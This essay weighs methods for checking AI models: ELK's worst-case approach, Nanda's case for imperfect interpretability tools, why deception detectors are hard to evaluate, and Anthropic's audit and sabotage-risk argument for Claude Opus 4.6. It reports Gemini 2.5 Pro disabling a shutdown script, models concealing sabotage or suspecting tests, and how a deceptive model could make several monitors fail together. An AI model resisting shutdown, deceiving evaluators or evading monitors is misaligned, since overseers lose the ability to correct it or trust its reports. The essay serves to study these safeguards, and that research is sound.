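The developer could run a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged answers. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it will flag 81 of the bad answers and about 40 of the good ones, so about two-thirds of the answers flagged by both will be bad. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, that share stays at 4%. The second detector is useful only to the extent that it fails on different inputs, which the developer can't tell from its error rate alone.

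### When one counterexample is enough

Some researchers reject a method as soon as they can describe a single plausible case in which it fails. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this approach for the Alignment Research Center, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera would show after each of many plans, and people choose the plan with the best predicted video. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake might also produce a good video. If the AI predicts that video correctly because it has worked out that the diamond will be swapped, its computation must contain the information that something is wrong. The problem is to train a component, called the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

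Training the reporter on scenes that people find easy to judge doesn't guarantee that it will stay honest on harder ones, because two different reporters would do equally well in this training. An honest reporter translates the AI's information into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when honesty matters and when people can't supply reliable training answers.

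Christiano and colleagues organise their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it could produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent or implausible. If that reply fails, they reject the strategy, however unlikely the situation. In the vault example, the breaker assumes that the AI reasons with a tidy diagram of variables and probabilities, known as a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues accept that real neural networks are messier, but argue that a general solution shouldn't fail just because a network works this way.

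The breaker must meet a demanding standard. A failure case counts only if the AI understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and has information showing that the answer is wrong.

The main reason for being so strict is that a method that works on AI systems of about human ability might stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find a replacement. *My research methodology*, Christiano's account of the approach, adds that the approach is fast, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious misalignment.

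A common objection is that these stories involve unrealistic networks. Christiano replied that powerful models will probably do some reasoning of the simple kinds in the stories, and that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning. This is persuasive for techniques that claim to work on any model, but less so for those that rely on some regularity of real networks, since a story can leave out the regularity. Christiano does discard impossible stories, such as one that required a computer to simulate in detail a world containing the computer itself. After he changed that story to avoid this, the problem it described remained.

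A counterexample of this kind shows that a strategy is not a general solution, but it doesn't show how often the strategy would fail. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged this in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its public call for strategies, which says the bad situations "may or may not come up in practice". The center's later plan to train against an estimated rate of catastrophe does take frequency into account. The worst-case requirement now applies to the estimator, which has to stay accurate even when something is working against it.

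### When an imperfect tool is still worth using

The opposite approach starts by assuming that every available check has serious flaws. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is the way to highly reliable safeguards. Many people have argued that it is, because a deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. People who argue this hold behavioural tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability, whose tools also make errors and miss things.

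Nanda doubts that current research, on interpretability or any other method, will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would still use interpretability as one of several defences, because its mistakes may differ from those of other checks. He also expects the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society to be easier to check than superintelligent ones, so a tool that helps only with these earlier systems would still be useful.

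The Google DeepMind team applies the same thinking to research. It recommends trying simple methods first and measuring progress on a proxy task, which researchers can score today and which stands in for the real goal. In one investigation, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although its behaviour looked like resistance to human control. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

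These two approaches are mostly meant for different questions. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a training strategy can be trusted with any model it might produce, and one plausible counterexample is enough to show that it can't. The same counterexample hardly affects Nanda's answer, because he asks whether a tool makes today's checks better. They also agree more than one might expect. Nanda doesn't offer a general solution, and Christiano wanted practical work to go on alongside the theory, partly because he saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight would come.

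They come into conflict when someone uses several imperfect checks to argue that a model is safe. As with the two detectors, the argument works only if the checks fail in different cases. A capable model trying to deceive its developers could cause all of them to fail together, and the 0% result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how one cause can spoil a whole set of tests. This seems to me the best reason to consider the worst case, even for people who don't expect to find a solution that covers it. Amodei, whose essay on interpretability prompted Nanda's, points to financial and safety-critical uses in which a few mistakes could be very harmful. A tool that is right on average isn't enough to establish whether a model is fit for those uses.

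In the comments on Nanda's essay, one reader worried that developers would become overconfident in interpretability and make decisions on that basis. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the pragmatic approach more broadly, and argues that NLAs are not useful for understanding or controlling a model. Nobody can trace an NLA's text to a particular part of the activation, and the text may include made-up reasoning of the very kind a monitor is meant to detect. This is a strong objection to using an NLA as a monitor, but a much weaker one to using it only to decide where to look, if someone then checks.

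### The shortage of realistic test cases

The calculation about alarms assumed that the detector catches 90% of bad answers. That figure is very hard to establish for a detector of deception. The false alarm rate is easier to measure, because developers can run the detector on ordinary conversations, nearly all of which are presumably honest. Measuring the detection rate requires known cases of deception. If a developer had 20 and the detector caught 18, the measured rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%.

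There may be fewer than 20 good cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They are most worried about strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons why apparent examples are hard to label.

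Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a response to the name without anything like an aim of misleading her. A detector that works on this model might not work on one that plans its deception. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the situation and see how the behaviour changes. For example, a dog that keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical is probably acting out of habit.

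The model may also be playing a part. In one prompt from MASK, a set of tests for honesty, the model is cast as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. MASK would label this reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, and the larger and newer ones mostly found them implausible. When asked who would write them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have raised that suspicion, so this doesn't prove that Gemini treated the scene as fiction when it answered the President.

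Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. With the MASK prompts, though, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If the instruction really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie, and a detector is right not to flag it. A researcher who labelled the answer deceptive would count that as a miss.

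Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems and found all of them useful but incomplete:

- Detect any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it aims to deceive. This requires fewer assumptions about motives, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
- Take labels from the chain of thought. This works well when a model writes down its intention to deceive, but it labels all unwritten deception as honest.
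- Train a false belief into a model. Researchers then have to check whether the model really holds the belief, which is the original difficulty again.
- Study behaviour in realistic tasks, where a model's actions can contradict its statements. Such cases have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.
- Train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. It might, but nobody could confirm this without realistic cases to test it on.

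They leave open the possibility that deception detectors work, but they worry that a developer who can't show this will have trouble justifying an expensive response to an alarm, such as pausing deployment, when there is no other evidence. The problem also affects decisions to release a model, because the absence of an alarm supports a release only if the detector would probably have sounded one for a deceptive model.

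A deception detector might also fail to generalise because different kinds of deception share no internal mechanism. Good results on one kind would then not be evidence about the others. Smith and colleagues suggest the more modest approach of specifying a behaviour that a detector should find in current models and testing the detector on it. An example might be reasoning that has become misleading because training rewarded it for looking convincing. This is more practical, but the developer can then claim only that the detector finds that behaviour.

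### The replies in Russian

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic used several fallible tools to investigate its behaviour. Early versions of the model sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish or Arabic when the prompt was entirely in English. One such prompt mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the NLA explanations for this conversation and found references to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" wasn't necessary for the Russian response.

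NLAs invent details, so they could have invented the references to Russian. The researchers therefore counted the languages mentioned in the explanations for five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the explanations mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. If the NLA were naming languages at random, it would have named the wrong ones as well.

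Because the fixation began before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess a user's "real" language from slight hints. The researchers later found such data.

Here the NLA could be wrong without doing much damage. A false hint would have led to a fruitless search, and the main evidence was data that people could read for themselves. The match doesn't prove that the data caused every switch. To establish that, the team would have to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the switches stopped. The hint may also have been less valuable than it looks, since the CHIVE researchers found that older Claude models often guessed the cause of this behaviour from a description alone.

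A second case from the audit shows why a worrying explanation also needs checking. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations referred to deception, which someone could have read as a plan to mislead the user, but these references appeared only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. They then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. The graphs indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that this earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

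It was harder to check the NLA's evidence that the model suspected it was being tested. The researchers ran the NLA at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the explanations referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. To see how often the method raised false alarms, they also ran it on 50 ordinary coding conversations and flagged two, or 4%, both of which were about designing evaluations. With a sample this small, the true rate for ordinary coding conversations could be between about 0.5% and 14%. An evaluation with just over 5% of its transcripts flagged may therefore be no different from ordinary use.

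The method also missed cases on a test that gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail. The model mentioned suspecting a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, probably because 50 positions are a small part of a response thousands of words long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A low value is weak evidence that the model mistook a test for real use.

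### How Anthropic weighed the evidence

In the model's system card, Anthropic described its interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour. It reported increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but judged that none was serious enough to affect its decision to deploy.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gives the fuller argument. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The argument that Claude Opus 4.6 has no consistent dangerous goals rests on three claims:

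- Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce such goals. Similar earlier models had been in wide use without showing signs of them.
- Simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring and outside testing found no evidence of them.
- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from these tests.

Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient alone. It combines them with the limits on what the model can do and the safeguards around it, and judges the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible". Interpretability has only a supporting role, and Anthropic describes its interpretability work on recent models as limited. If an interpretability tool had missed something, the argument would be weaker but would not fail.

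However, unlike two good detectors, the claims are not independent. If the model could hide its goals, the tests that found nothing would be much weaker evidence, and so would the uneventful record of earlier models if they could hide theirs too. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might avoid all suspicious behaviour for months because it couldn't risk being caught, but thinks it very unlikely that this would develop without earlier warning signs. The clustering problem also weakens its argument for goals that appear only in certain situations, because finding them depends more on which scenarios the testers chose.

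In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and wouldn't reliably lead to the right decision for later models. He also objected that outside testers had only days to examine the model, and that Claude did most of the evaluating with little human supervision. Claude's role matters when judging whether another check would catch a mistake, because a model and a close relative that evaluates it may well have the same blind spots.

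### Three failures from earlier tests

The same questions give different verdicts on three failures described earlier.

Faithfulness scores misrank circuits at a measured rate, and under resampling most of the mistakes have minor consequences. Faithfulness is therefore an imperfect but usable guide to which circuit to study next. A high score would be unsafe as the only reason to edit a deployed model, particularly if an automated search selected the circuit for that score.

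Confabulation by NLAs is a very common method failure. It does little harm when someone can check the claim against the text or the training data, as in the Russian case. But an NLA's claim about a hidden goal should not be the only basis for a release decision, because there may be nothing to check it against.

The CHIVE result shows a lack of benefit rather than dangerous errors, although some of the tools made one predictor worse. It means the tools are unnecessary where a developer can rerun an edited prompt, but it gives no error rate for questions that editing the prompt can't answer.
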